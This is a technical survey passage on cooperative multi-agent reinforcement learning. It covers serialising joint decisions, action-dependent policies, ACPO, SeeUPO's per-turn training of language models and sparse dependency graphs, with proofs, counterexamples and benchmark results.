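Submodular rewards do put a floor under the loss. As in the drone example, an extra contribution is worth less the more the team already covers. Let $f$ be the reward for a set of choices in a one-step game, with $f(\varnothing)=0$, and assume that adding a choice never lowers it. Take any equilibrium $a$ and an optimal joint action $o$, and write $a_{-i}$ for the equilibrium choices without agent $i$'s. Then

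$$f(o)\le f(a\cup o)\le f(a)+\sum_i\big[f(a_{-i}\cup\{o_i\})-f(a_{-i})\big]\le f(a)+\sum_i\big[f(a)-f(a_{-i})\big]\le2f(a).$$

The set $a\cup o$ describes an imaginary team in which every agent $i$ carries out both $a_i$ and $o_i$. The second step uses diminishing returns, since $o_i$ adds at least as much to the smaller set $a_{-i}$ as to a larger one. The third step uses the equilibrium condition that agent $i$ cannot gain by replacing $a_i$ with $o_i$. The last step uses diminishing returns again, because the agents' individual contributions, each measured with all the others present, sum to at most the team's total value. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least half the optimal value.

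The same bound holds if the agents start with no choices made and each chooses once, in turn, adding as much value as it can to the choices before it. Chen and colleagues' 2026 guarantee for submodular team rewards extends this factor of one half from single actions to policies over many steps.

The proof cannot guarantee more than one half. Suppose four sites, P, Q, R and S, are each worth 1 if at least one agent watches them. Agent 1 can watch either P alone or both Q and R, and agent 2 can watch either Q alone or both P and S. If they watch P and Q, the team gets 2. If one agent switches to its pair, it adds one new site but leaves its old one unwatched, so the total is still 2. The tie-breaking rule therefore keeps both agents where they are, even though the team would get 4 if both switched.

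## Does sequential best response become optimal if later agents react to earlier ones?

Sequential best response gets stuck at (A,A) in the 3 by 3 game because agent 1 assumes agent 2 will keep playing A. If agent 2 instead sees agent 1's choice and plays its best reply, agent 1 can expect 5 from A, 10 from B and 20 from C, so it picks C. The team then reaches the optimum, even though each agent still maximises only over its own actions.

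For sequential best response to be optimal, agent 2 needs a good reply to each of agent 1's actions, and most of the difficulty comes from the replies to actions that agent 1 never plays.

### Serialising the team's decision

Serialisation rewrites one simultaneous decision by $n$ agents as a chain of $n$ single-agent decisions. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) credits the idea to an earlier book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework*, spell out the construction for a multi-agent MDP:

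- Each state $s$ gains intermediate states $(s,a_1)$, $(s,a_1,a_2)$ and so on up to $(s,a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$, which record the actions already chosen.
- In state $(s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$, agent $i$ picks $a_i$. If other agents have yet to choose, the only effect is to add $a_i$ to the record, and the reward is 0.
- After agent $n$ chooses, the team receives $r(s,a)$ and moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$.
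- Each of these small steps has the discount factor $\gamma'=\gamma^{1/n}$, so that $n$ of them together discount by $\gamma$.

A policy for this new problem gives each agent a rule $\mu_i(a_i\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$. The product of these rules is a joint policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i\mu_i(a_i\mid s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$, and by the chain rule of probability, any joint policy can be written this way. This includes the shared coin policy, because agent 1 can toss the coin and the others can copy agent 1. The two problems therefore allow the same team behaviour.

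They also rank policies in the same way. The reward for time step $t$ arrives after $tn+n-1$ small steps, so its discount is $(\gamma')^{tn+n-1}=\gamma^t\,\gamma^{(n-1)/n}$. Hence

$$V_{\text{serial}}(s)=\gamma^{(n-1)/n}\,V^\pi(s)$$

for every policy and every original state. If $\gamma>0$, the constant is positive, and a policy that is optimal in one problem is optimal in the other. Matsunaga and colleagues derive the same constant. Ye and colleagues print its inverse, which looks like a slip but does no harm, because only the ranking matters. (For agents with private observations, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, prove that serialising also loses nothing.)

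Ye and colleagues also call the match between the two sets of policies a bijection, which is not quite right. Two sets of rules produce the same joint policy if they differ only in how later agents reply to actions that earlier agents never choose. This matters once the agents start improving their rules.

### Nested maxima equal the joint maximum

Take two agents, a state $s$ and any value function $V$. If agent 2 gives its best reply to every $a_1$, and agent 1 chooses with those replies in mind, the team obtains

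$$\max_{a_1}\max_{a_2}Q^V(s,a_1,a_2)=\max_{(a_1,a_2)}Q^V(s,a_1,a_2)=TV(s).$$

The nested maximum equals the joint maximum. It cannot be larger, because it is the value of some joint action. It cannot be smaller, because if $(a_1^*,a_2^*)$ is the best joint action, agent 1 can choose $a_1^*$, and agent 2's best reply is then worth at least as much as $a_2^*$.

For $n$ agents, work backwards from the last. Let $W_n=Q^V(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ and define

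$$W_{i-1}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})=\max_{a_i}W_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_i).$$

Suppose $W_i$ is the highest value of $Q^V$ that agents $i+1$ to $n$ can reach together, given the actions before them. This holds for $i=n$, where no agents are left to choose. If we treat agent $i$ as the first agent and all later agents together as the second, the two-agent argument shows that $W_{i-1}$ is the highest value agents $i$ to $n$ can reach together. Repeating this step down to $i=1$ gives $W_0(s)=TV(s)$.

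A chain of single-agent maximisations therefore applies the full Bellman operator, apart from the constant discount. Since the serialised problem is an ordinary MDP, the single-agent proofs apply unchanged, and policy iteration cannot stop at a suboptimal policy. The order of the agents doesn't affect the result. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) avoids choosing an order by having a single controller first pick a shared signal, called a latent consensus, and then pick all the actions given that signal.

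Serialisation doesn't reduce the computation needed for exact planning. With ten agents and five actions each, the last agent must compare its actions after each of $5^9=1{,}953{,}125$ combinations of earlier choices. Planning for all ten agents in sequence takes 12,207,030 evaluations per state, compared with 9,765,625 for maximising directly over joint actions.

The savings come when the team needs a decision only for its current state. Bertsekas's rollout method, in which the agents choose in turn, then needs only 50 evaluations. But each agent assumes that later agents will follow a fixed starting policy and won't react to its choice, as at (A,A). *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* derives a weaker improvement guarantee for this method than for joint lookahead, although the two performed about equally well in its experiments.

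### Replies to actions that nobody plays

Bertsekas notes that reacting to earlier agents doesn't increase the value a team can achieve. If agent 1 always plays $\mu_1(s)$, agent 2 can replace its rule $\mu_2(s,a_1)$ with the fixed action $\mu_2(s,\mu_1(s))$, and later agents can do the same. This gives a product policy with the same value, so a team can plan with reactive rules and still act simultaneously.

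He concludes that starting from reactive policies is no more general in theory. This is true of the values a team can reach, but reactive rules change where improvement stops. In the 3 by 3 game, "both play A" and "agent 1 plays A and agent 2 copies agent 1" both earn 5. Neither agent can improve on the first policy alone, but under the second, agent 1 can switch to C, agent 2 will copy the move, and the team earns 20.

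Game theorists use subgame perfection to separate these cases. A subgame perfect equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium after every sequence of earlier moves, including sequences the players never produce. Suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays A whatever agent 1 does. This is a Nash equilibrium of the serialised game, since agent 1 would get −20 by switching and A is agent 2's best reply to A. It isn't subgame perfect, because agent 2's best reply to C is C.

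When all agents share one reward, every subgame perfect equilibrium is globally optimal. Exactly one agent chooses in each intermediate state of the serialised MDP, and subgame perfection requires that this agent cannot gain by choosing differently there. This is Bellman's condition for that state. If it holds in every state, the single-agent proof shows that the joint policy is optimal. Unlike ordinary sequential best response, this needs no tie-breaking rule, because two equally good replies by agent 2 are worth the same to agent 1.

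The action combinations that earlier agents don't play are like the unvisited room in the corridor. In each state, the last of the ten agents needs a reply to each of nearly two million combinations, but a deterministic team uses only one of those replies.

Ye and colleagues prove that any single-agent algorithm with an optimality guarantee keeps it when applied to the serialised problem. Each agent then extracts its own policy by working through the whole chain from the shared state. The single-agent algorithm's exploration requirements still apply. Tabular Q-learning, for example, must keep trying every action in every state, which here means every reply to every combination of earlier agents' actions.

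### Agent-Chained Policy Optimization

Agents that act at the same moment cannot see one another's choices. Agent-Chained Policy Optimization (ACPO), which Matsunaga and colleagues introduced in June 2026, lets each agent react to a belief about the earlier agents' actions. If agent 2 knows the state and agent 1's policy, it can compute the distribution $\varphi_1$ from which agent 1 will draw its action. No communication is necessary. Agent $i$'s belief multiplies the distributions of the agents before it:

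$$b_i(a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})=\prod_{j<i}\varphi_j(a_j).$$

The method then treats a whole distribution $\varphi_i$ as agent $i$'s choice, and the random draw from it as part of the environment. The agents' value functions form a chain,

$$Q_i(s,b_i,\varphi_i)=\gamma'\,Q_{i+1}(s,b_{i+1},\varphi_{i+1})\quad\text{for } i<n,$$

$$Q_n(s,b_n,\varphi_n)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma'\,Q_1(s',\varphi_1')\big].$$

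Here $b_{i+1}$ adds $\varphi_i$ to the belief $b_i$, and each later distribution comes from the corresponding agent's current policy. Only the last agent's equation contains the reward. The other agents learn how good their choices are from the value of the next agent's position.

Tabular ACPO computes these values exactly and then lets every agent pick its best distribution for every state and every belief. All agents can update at once, which was dangerous for agents with ordinary policies. Here each agent controls its own states within a single MDP, so updating them all is standard policy iteration.

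Matsunaga and colleagues prove that sequential best response converges to a globally optimal policy from any start when each agent acts on its beliefs about earlier agents' actions. The team's expected reward is linear in each agent's action distribution when the others stay fixed, so some single action is always at least as good as randomising. The agents can therefore consider only deterministic choices, in which case they know the earlier actions with certainty and the method becomes policy iteration on the serialised MDP. The optimality guarantee comes from serialisation, and the beliefs are useful mainly for training randomised policies when agents cannot see one another's sampled actions.

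The 3 by 3 game shows how the method escapes (A,A). Initially, agent 1 plays A, and agent 2 plays A regardless of what it believes.

| | Agent 2's replies to A, B, C | Payoff from A, B, C for agent 1 | Agent 1's choice | Team's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, A, A | 5, −20, −20 | A | 5 |
| After round 1 | A, B, C | 5, 10, 20 | A | 5 |
| After round 2 | A, B, C | 5, 10, 20 | C | 20 |

In round 1, agent 1 still compares its actions using agent 2's old replies, so it keeps A. The team's payoff doesn't change, so a program that halts when the return stops rising would halt here. But agent 2 has learned how to reply to B and C, and in round 2 agent 1 uses these new replies to choose its action. In a one-step game with $n$ agents, correct replies spread back from the last agent by at least one agent per round, so $n$ rounds are always enough.

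This approach requires each agent to know the current policies of the agents before it, which Matsunaga and colleagues call a standard assumption in game theory. In practice, the agents can share one network that takes an agent's number as input, or keep copies of one another's networks. Agent $i$ must evaluate $i-1$ other policies before it acts, so a team of twelve needs 66 extra evaluations per decision. If the agents have different observations, they can only estimate the others' distributions.

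### Does the deep-learning version keep the guarantee?

The theorem doesn't cover the main practical version, which combines ACPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the single-agent method that HAPPO builds on. This version's neural networks learn from the beliefs that arise during play, whereas the tabular algorithm finds the best reply to every belief.

It also simplifies the gradient by treating each belief as fixed, which leaves out how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the later agents' replies. Matsunaga and colleagues state that the simplified gradient is exact only for the last agent.

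In the 3 by 3 game, this version could get stuck where the tabular one escapes. Suppose agent 1 plays A 98% of the time, and agent 2 replies to that distribution with A. When agent 1 draws C, agent 2 doesn't see the draw and still plays A. The team gets −20, so training makes C rarer. Restoring the missing part of the gradient wouldn't help near (A,A), because A remains the best reply to a slightly different distribution. The tabular algorithm succeeds because it evaluates a much larger change, in which agent 1 commits fully to C and agent 2 knows it.

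The deep-learning version nevertheless does well on benchmarks. On SMACv2, a set of simulated StarCraft battles, Matsunaga and colleagues report these mean returns and standard errors over five training runs:

| Battle | HAPPO | QMIX | ACPO with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 15.93 ± 0.54 | 16.53 ± 0.55 | 16.98 ± 0.47 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 11.81 ± 0.63 | 14.33 ± 0.63 | 12.82 ± 1.39 |
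| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 13.39 ± 0.50 | 14.53 ± 1.06 | 15.23 ± 0.30 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 10.57 ± 0.58 | 13.50 ± 0.73 | 13.98 ± 1.43 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 10.77 ± 0.35 | 14.61 ± 0.66 | 13.52 ± 1.18 |

ACPO's mean is higher than HAPPO's in all five battles, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. ACPO and QMIX are much closer. QMIX scores higher in both Zerg battles, and ACPO's leads in the other three are small relative to the standard errors.

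ACPO's clearest gains came in a simulated warehouse where robots fetch and deliver shelves. It beat HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO (a version of PPO in which all agents update independently) with teams of 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots, and its lead grew with team size. QMIX learned nothing useful. With 12 robots, training took 23 hours for ACPO, 16 for MAPPO and 82 for HAPPO, whose agents must update one after another.

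In an ablation, Matsunaga and colleagues kept the beliefs as inputs but removed the chained advantage estimates, and performance fell back to roughly MAPPO's level. The chain therefore seems to improve learning by giving each agent a better estimate of its own contribution. Nobody has computed the global optimum for these tasks, so it is unknown whether any of these teams came close to it.

### Treating the turns of a language model as agents

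In some problems, agents act in order and later ones can observe what earlier ones did. One example is a language model that completes a task over several turns, with its earlier responses available at each turn. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats each turn as a separate agent that receives the initial task and all earlier responses. All turns share the reward for the final result. The method updates the last turn first and works back to turn 1.

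Each update is a mirror learning step. Theorem 2 of the paper states that, with exact advantages, the values converge and every limit point of the policies is globally optimal. The proof first shows that the return never falls and that no turn's update can improve a limit policy. It then argues that the last turn must be optimal after every history of earlier responses. The future values for the turn before it are then correct, so that turn must be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies back to turn 1.

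The claim about every history doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. Each turn's update averages over the histories that the earlier turns produce. The theorem assumes that every initial task has a positive probability, but not that every earlier response does.

The 3 by 3 game, played over two turns, gives a counterexample. Suppose the first agent plays A and the second always plays A, whatever the first agent plays. Changing how the second agent responds to C doesn't affect its objective, because C never occurs, so it may keep its rule. The first agent then has no reason to leave A. The policy can stay there forever with a payoff of 5, and the theorem's conclusion fails. One repair is to require an exact update after every possible history, as tabular ACPO does.

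A language model gives every response a positive probability, which avoids this exact case, but that probability may become too small to matter before the later turns have learned how to reply. Hu and colleagues write that all later turns have already reached their optimal policies when a turn updates. That would be true if each turn could maximise fully after every history, but their method limits the size of each update step.

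Suppose both turns start by playing A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, whatever came before. Suppose also that each update can change a probability by at most a fifth of its current value, the width of SeeUPO's clipping band. When turn 1 first updates, turn 2 answers C with C only 1.2% of the time, so C is still a very poor choice for turn 1. C becomes better than A only once turn 2 answers it with C more than 62.5% of the time, which takes 23 updates. By then, turn 1's probability of playing C can have fallen from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000. Training would still recover if the updates were calculated exactly. But with 256 sampled attempts per update, as in SeeUPO's experiments, the pair (C,C) would appear in only about one batch in 40 even at the start.

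The proof doesn't require later turns to be optimal during training, since its backward induction applies to the limit policy. For the same reason, the reverse order is not essential to reaching the optimum. If each turn's update maximises exactly after every history, updating from first to last also reaches it. The last turn is correct after one pass, the last two after two passes, and all $T$ turns after at most $T$ passes. The reverse order is faster because it needs only one pass.

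The proof also assumes that each turn has its own policy, but SeeUPO trains one network for all turns, so an update for turn 1 can change the replies just learned for the last turn. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that a large network has enough capacity to behave differently at different turns. This is plausible, but the proof still doesn't apply to a shared network.

### SeeUPO's results and the order of updates

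Hu and colleagues trained two 14-billion-parameter language models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-14B. They tested them on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which tests software tool use. They compared SeeUPO with PPO and with GRPO and GSPO, two methods that estimate advantages by comparing several attempts at the same task. The scores are percentages, averaged over four attempts per task.

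| Training method | AppWorld, Qwen3 | BFCL v4, Qwen3 | AppWorld, Qwen2.5 | BFCL v4, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| PPO | 35.1 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| GRPO | 40.4 | 44.5 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| GSPO | 32.9 | 45.8 | 24.1 | 50.8 |
| SeeUPO | 63.6 | 58.0 | 50.9 | 55.3 |

SeeUPO leads in every column, by 23 points on AppWorld with Qwen3 and by 4 to 12 points elsewhere. Its training steps took roughly 1.4 to 1.65 times as long as those of the other methods, averaged over the two benchmarks.

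Using Qwen3, Hu and colleagues varied the update order and how they rescaled the advantage estimates to find out what caused the gains. Their standard method rescales them over a whole batch.

| Version of SeeUPO | AppWorld | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn first, rescaled over the batch | 63.6 | 58.0 |
| First turn first | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| Random order | 33.3 | 51.3 |
| Last turn first, rescaled within each task | 62.4 | 58.2 |
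| Last turn first, no rescaling | 39.9 | 54.3 |

Hu and colleagues take the reverse order's top result as confirmation of their theory, but the other two orders don't fit that explanation well. If the benefit came from updating later turns before earlier ones, a random order should rank between the other two, since it does this about half the time. But it came last, well below the order that never updates later turns first. Something else must be hurting the random order, perhaps the way updates interact through the shared network. The paper also gives no error bars for these comparisons.

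Rescaling made a bigger difference than reversing the order. On AppWorld, moving from first-turn-first to last-turn-first added about 7 points, while rescaling over the batch added about 24. The version without rescaling keeps the conditions the theory requires. It scored slightly below GRPO on AppWorld but beat it by about 10 points on BFCL v4. Rescaling within each task breaks those conditions, according to the paper's analysis, but it did about as well as the standard method on both benchmarks.

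## How few of the others' actions must each agent see?

Serialisation reaches the optimum because each agent can react to everyone who chose before it, but this also makes it computationally demanding. In many teams, most combinations of earlier choices differ only in ways that don't affect the last agent's decision. For example, a traffic signal must coordinate with neighbouring junctions, but it can probably ignore one across town.

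In June 2025, Ding and colleagues proved that a team can drop many of these dependencies and keep the guarantee. Given a coordination graph, their theorem specifies whose actions each agent must see. For ten agents in a line with five actions each, this reduces the number of replies the last agent needs from 1,953,125 to five. The next section considers whether the team's value function really has a sparse coordination graph.

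### Local optimality on a dependency graph

An action dependency graph has an arrow from agent $j$ to agent $i$ if $i$ sees $j$'s action before choosing its own. The arrows form no loops, so we can number the agents so that each sees only the actions of lower-numbered agents. If $D_i$ is the set of agents whose actions agent $i$ sees, then agent $i$'s policy is $\pi_i(a_i\mid s,a_{D_i})$. A graph with no arrows gives a product policy, and a graph with every possible arrow gives the serialised chain.

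Ding and colleagues define a version of equilibrium that depends on the graph. A joint policy $\pi$ is locally optimal with respect to the graph if, for every state $s$, every agent $i$ and every combination $a_{D_i}$ of actions that agent $i$ might see, its rule solves

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]\quad\text{with } a_{D_i}\text{ held fixed.}$$

In this expectation all other agents follow their current policies, so later agents who see agent $i$'s action react to it.

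As in subgame perfection, an agent must reply well even to actions that nobody currently plays. If the graph has no arrows, an agent has no actions to reply to, so the definition reduces to agent-by-agent optimality. Adding every arrow turns the definition into subgame perfection in the serialised game, which guarantees the global optimum. The theorem covers the graphs in between, where the position of the arrows matters more than their number.

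### Three agents in a line

Ding and colleagues illustrate this with three agents who each choose 0 or 1. Agents 1 and 2 share a payoff, and so do agents 2 and 3, but not agents 1 and 3. The team gets 2 if everyone chooses 0 and 1.2 if everyone chooses 1. To fill in the other cases, suppose each linked pair earns 1 if both choose 0, 0.6 if both choose 1, and 0 if they differ. Everyone choosing 1 is then a Nash equilibrium, because the team loses 0.6 if only agent 1 or only agent 3 switches, and 1.2 if only agent 2 does.

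Now let agent 2 see agent 1's action, and agent 3 see agent 2's. Agent 3 does best to copy agent 2, because the team earns nothing when those two differ. If agent 1 plays 0, the team earns 2 when agent 2 copies it and 0.6 when agent 2 plays 1. If agent 1 plays 1, the team earns 1.2 when agent 2 copies it and 1 when agent 2 plays 0. So agent 2 also does best to copy, and the team earns 2 if agent 1 plays 0 and 1.2 if it plays 1. The only locally optimal policy is for everyone to play 0.

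Suppose instead that agent 2 sees both of the others and they see nobody. The team can then get stuck at 1.2, even though this graph also has two arrows and gives full information to the only agent who shares a payoff with both of the others. Let agents 1 and 3 play 1, and let agent 2 play 1 if both of them do and 0 otherwise. If agent 1 switches to 0, agent 2 follows, but agent 3 stays at 1, and the team gets 1 instead of 1.2. The same happens if agent 3 switches. Agent 2's replies are all best replies, because when its neighbours disagree, playing 0 earns 1 and playing 1 earns only 0.6. The policy is therefore locally optimal.

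Adding an arrow from agent 1 to agent 3 fixes this, even though those two agents share no payoff. If agent 1 plays 0, agent 3 can get the team a payoff of 2 by following, or 1 by keeping its current action. Agent 3 therefore follows, so agent 1 gains by switching to 0.

### The condition and its proof

The general rule is that agent $i$ must see exactly those earlier agents who share a coordination-graph edge with agent $i$ or with any agent after it:

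$$D_i=\{\,j<i:\ j\text{ shares an edge with some agent }k\ge i\,\}.$$

If this holds for every agent, any locally optimal policy is globally optimal. In the failed graph, the agents choose in the order 1, 3, 2. Agent 1 shares an edge with agent 2, which chooses after agent 3, so agent 3 must see agent 1. In the chain, agent 3 needs to see only agent 2, and agent 2 only agent 1.

The proof works from the last agent back to the first. Fix a state and an agent $i$, and sort the terms of $Q^\pi$ by whether they involve agent $i$ or anyone after it. The other agent in each such term is either one of the agents $i$ to $n$ or, by the condition, a member of $D_i$. The remaining terms involve only agents before $i$. This gives

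$$Q^\pi(s,a)=F_i(s,a_{D_i},a_i,\dots,a_n)+G_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}).$$

The split assumes that $Q^\pi$ is a sum over the edges of the coordination graph and that $D_i$ includes every earlier agent with an edge to agent $i$ or to a later agent.

Agents after $i$ see only the actions of agents in $D_i$, of agent $i$, and of one another. If an agent $k$ after $i$ sees the action of an agent $j$ before $i$, then by the condition $j$ shares an edge with $k$ or with an agent after $k$. In either case, $j$ shares an edge with an agent after $i$, so $j$ belongs to $D_i$. This step works only if the sets are no larger than the condition requires.

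Earlier actions that agent $i$ cannot see therefore don't affect its best choice. They don't enter $F_i$, either directly or through later agents' replies. They enter $G_i$, but agent $i$ cannot influence $G_i$, because the arrows have no loops and no earlier agent reacts to its action. So an action that is best on average over the unseen actions is also best against each of them.

Local optimality supplies the backward induction. The last agent's reply is best for every combination of the $n-1$ earlier actions, including those it doesn't see. Suppose that agents $i+1$ to $n$ together reach the highest possible $Q^\pi$ after every combination of earlier actions. Agent $i$ picks its best action given their replies, so agents $i$ to $n$ also reach the highest possible value, by the nested maximum that serialisation uses. Continuing back to agent 1 gives

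$$V^\pi(s)=\max_aQ^\pi(s,a)=TV^\pi(s).$$

This part requires every agent to know the state and to reply well to every combination of the others' actions it might see, including those no one plays. The rest of the proof is Bellman's argument that, because the equation holds in every state and $T$ has only one fixed point when $\gamma<1$, $V^\pi=V^*$.

The proof doesn't need the step about what later agents see. When the agents after $i$ reply optimally, they contribute the maximum of $F_i$ over their own actions, and this maximum doesn't depend on anything they see beyond $D_i$. The guarantee therefore still holds with extra arrows, and "exactly" in the condition can become "at least".

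Each term can also involve more than two agents. Ding and colleagues leave larger groups to future work, but the same proof applies if the coordination graph joins every pair of agents who appear in the same term, because $Q^\pi$ still splits into $F_i$ and $G_i$.

### From no dependencies to all of them

If the value function is additive, the coordination graph has no edges and no agent needs to see another's action. Every Nash equilibrium is then globally optimal, because each agent maximises its own term. Ding and colleagues note that this agrees with *Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Kuba and Yang, 2022). The lookahead $Q^\pi$ of the equilibrium policy must itself be additive, so additive rewards alone are not enough.

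If every pair of agents shares a term, each agent must see the actions of all its predecessors, and the theorem reduces to the serialised chain. A team that doesn't know its coordination graph can always assume this case, since every graph is a subgraph of the complete graph.

In *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had already proved that gradient learning on any dependency graph leads to a Nash equilibrium, assuming exact gradients and that each agent's policy converges. Under the same assumptions, learning on a complete graph, with every arrow present, leads to the optimum, provided that every combination of seen actions keeps a positive probability. (The convergence theorem for SeeUPO lacked an assumption of this kind.) For sparse graphs they guaranteed only an equilibrium, and the 2025 theorem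 fills this gap.

A team may also consist of separate groups whose members all depend on one another but not on anyone outside. If agents are numbered group by group, each needs to see only the actions of earlier members of its own group. In *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved a corresponding result for gradient learning and bounded the loss when the groups are only approximately separate.

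### The link to variable elimination

The arrow from agent 1 to agent 3 has a counterpart in variable elimination, the exact method of Guestrin and colleagues. Suppose we eliminate agent 2 first by working out its best reply to every pair $(a_1,a_3)$. The resulting table of values depends on both actions, so agents 1 and 3 now share a term they didn't share before. *Joint Power Allocation in Interference-Limited Networks via Distributed Coordinated Learning* (2018) has a four-agent example in which removing agent 4 creates such an "induced edge" between agents 2 and 3.

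*Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) describes each choice in the return pass, when the agents look up their actions, as a best response to the agents already visited. A table of best responses to earlier agents' actions is an action-dependent policy.

Variable elimination builds its tables when the team needs a decision and rebuilds them in the next state. With a dependency graph, the team learns the replies in advance, so in a known state each agent only has to look up one reply.

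The theorem sometimes requires more arrows than variable elimination does. One example is a hub agent with three arms, each consisting of a middle agent and an end agent. Variable elimination can remove the end agents, then the middle agents, then the hub, so that each reply depends on only one other agent. Under the theorem's condition, at least one agent must see two or more others, whatever order the agents choose in. If the hub chooses first and the arms follow one after another, the end agent of the first arm must see the hub as well as its middle agent, because the hub shares edges with middle agents who choose later.

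That extra arrow is unnecessary. The agents in the other arms react to the hub in the same way whatever this end agent does, so the hub's action cannot change the end agent's best choice. It is enough for agent $i$ to see the earlier agents it can reach in the coordination graph, either directly or along a path that passes only through later agents. These are the agents in its variable-elimination table. Backward induction still works with them, so the published condition is sufficient but not necessary. On lines, rings and stars, the two conditions are the same if the agents are ordered well.

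### What the shape of the graph costs

If each agent has five actions, an agent that sees the actions of $k$ others must choose a reply to each of $5^k$ combinations. It compares five actions for each combination, so it makes $5^{k+1}$ evaluations. Adding these up over the team gives the number of evaluations in one planning pass in one state.

| Coordination graph | Order of choosing | Most agents that anyone sees | Evaluations per state |
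|---|---|---|---|
| Line of 10 | End to end | 1 | 230 |
| Star of 10 | Hub first | 1 | 230 |
| Ring of 10 | Around the ring | 2 | 1,030 |
| 3 by 3 grid | Row by row | 3 | 3,405 |
| Two separate groups of 5 | Group by group | 4 | 7,810 |
| Star of 10 | Hub last | 9 | 12,207,030 |
| Complete graph of 10 | Any | 9 | 12,207,030 |

In the ring, each agent must see the actions of its predecessor and agent 1, because the last agent must coordinate with agent 1. Variable elimination needs the same total for this ring. More generally, *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) gives the running time of variable elimination as roughly the number of agents times the number of actions raised to the power $w$, where $w$ is the size of the largest group the method must handle at once.

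The two stars have the same coordination graph and differ only in whether the hub chooses first or last. If the hub chooses first, the other agents need to see only its action, and they can all choose at the same time. If it chooses last, each of the others must see the actions of all the agents before it, so the sparse graph doesn't reduce what they need to see. Order often matters less than this. In a six-variable example in *Bucket Elimination* (2013), reversing the order increases the largest table from two variables to three.

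On an $m$ by $m$ grid, each agent has at most four neighbours, but if agents are taken row by row, an agent may have to see the actions of $m$ others, and no order brings the largest number below $m$. On a 10 by 10 grid with five actions per agent, an agent in the middle needs a reply to each of $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ combinations of the others' actions. That is far fewer than the whole team's $5^{100}$ joint actions, but as many as the joint actions of ten agents with no structure.

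Finding the best order is hard. Ding and colleagues compare it to finding the best order for variable elimination, which is NP-hard, and *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) adds that for some problems every order requires a lot of computation. Ding and colleagues suggest a greedy method, which doesn't always find the best order. It numbers the agents from last to first, at each step picking the agent that leaves the fewest earlier agents to see. On a line it goes from one end to the other, and on a star it picks the outer agents before the hub.

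No choice of arrows makes the best joint action easy to find on every coordination graph. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs* that finding the best joint action on a general coordination graph is NP-hard, as is approximating it within a constant factor. They therefore restrict the team to classes of graph on which it can be found exactly in polynomial time.

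### Policy iteration with sparse dependencies

The theorem shows that locally optimal policies are good but doesn't give a way to find one. To find one, Ding and colleagues adapt Bertsekas's agent-by-agent policy iteration. They change it so that agent $i$ finds a best action for every combination of actions it might see, using the new rules of the agents before it and the old rules of the agents after it.

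In the line game with the chain of arrows, suppose everyone starts by playing 1 regardless of what they see. In round 1, agent 1 keeps playing 1 because that yields 1.2, while switching to 0 would yield 0.6. Agent 2 learns to copy agent 1, because answering 0 with 0 is worth 1 and answering it with 1 is worth 0.6. Agent 3 learns to copy agent 2. The team still gets 1.2, but in round 2 agent 1 finds that playing 0 now leads to a payoff of 2.

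Ding and colleagues prove that this algorithm reaches a globally optimal policy in finitely many rounds under three assumptions:

- The dependency graph meets the condition.
- The lookahead splits along the coordination graph. This doesn't have to be true of every policy along the way, as long as it is true of the value function on which the process settles.
- No agent ever faces a tie between best actions.

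As in Bertsekas's version, the finite number of deterministic policies means that the value stays constant from some round on. The last agent's best replies then depend only on $F_n$, which no longer changes, and without ties they are the same in every later round. Once they are fixed, the replies of the agent before it become fixed too, and so on back to agent 1. The resulting policy is locally optimal, and the theorem applies. (Finiteness is essential to this proof. Liu, Jing and Wang (2026), in *Action-Dependent Policies for Multi-Agent Linear Quadratic Regulation*, who study continuous actions, note that the earlier results don't extend to them directly.)

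The assumption about ties is strong, since even one tie after a combination of actions that nobody plays violates it. In practice, Bertsekas's tie-breaking rule can replace the assumption, and the argument still holds.

If the graph condition fails, the value still converges, but the agents' policies may not. The value depends only on the actions the team plays, so two agents could keep revising their replies to an action that nobody plays, each revision changing the other's best reply, without affecting the value. Ding and colleagues left this problem open in 2025. Their follow-up, *Sparse Action-Dependent Policy Iteration under Coordination Structures*, presented at a conference in August 2026, gives a policy iteration algorithm that converges to their graph-based equilibrium. Global optimality still depends on how the dependency graph relates to the coordination graph.

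### Tests on small games

Ding and colleagues first tested the algorithm on one-step games in which the agents form a star, a ring, a tree or a mesh. Each agent has five actions, numbered 0 to 4, and the payoffs contain many traps. In the five-agent ring, neighbours earn 1 if they match and 0.1 if they don't, with a few exceptions. In the largest exception, agents 1 and 5 together earn 10 if both choose action 1. The team falls into a trap if everyone chooses 0, because it gets 5 and no agent can improve that alone, while the best joint action yields 14.1.

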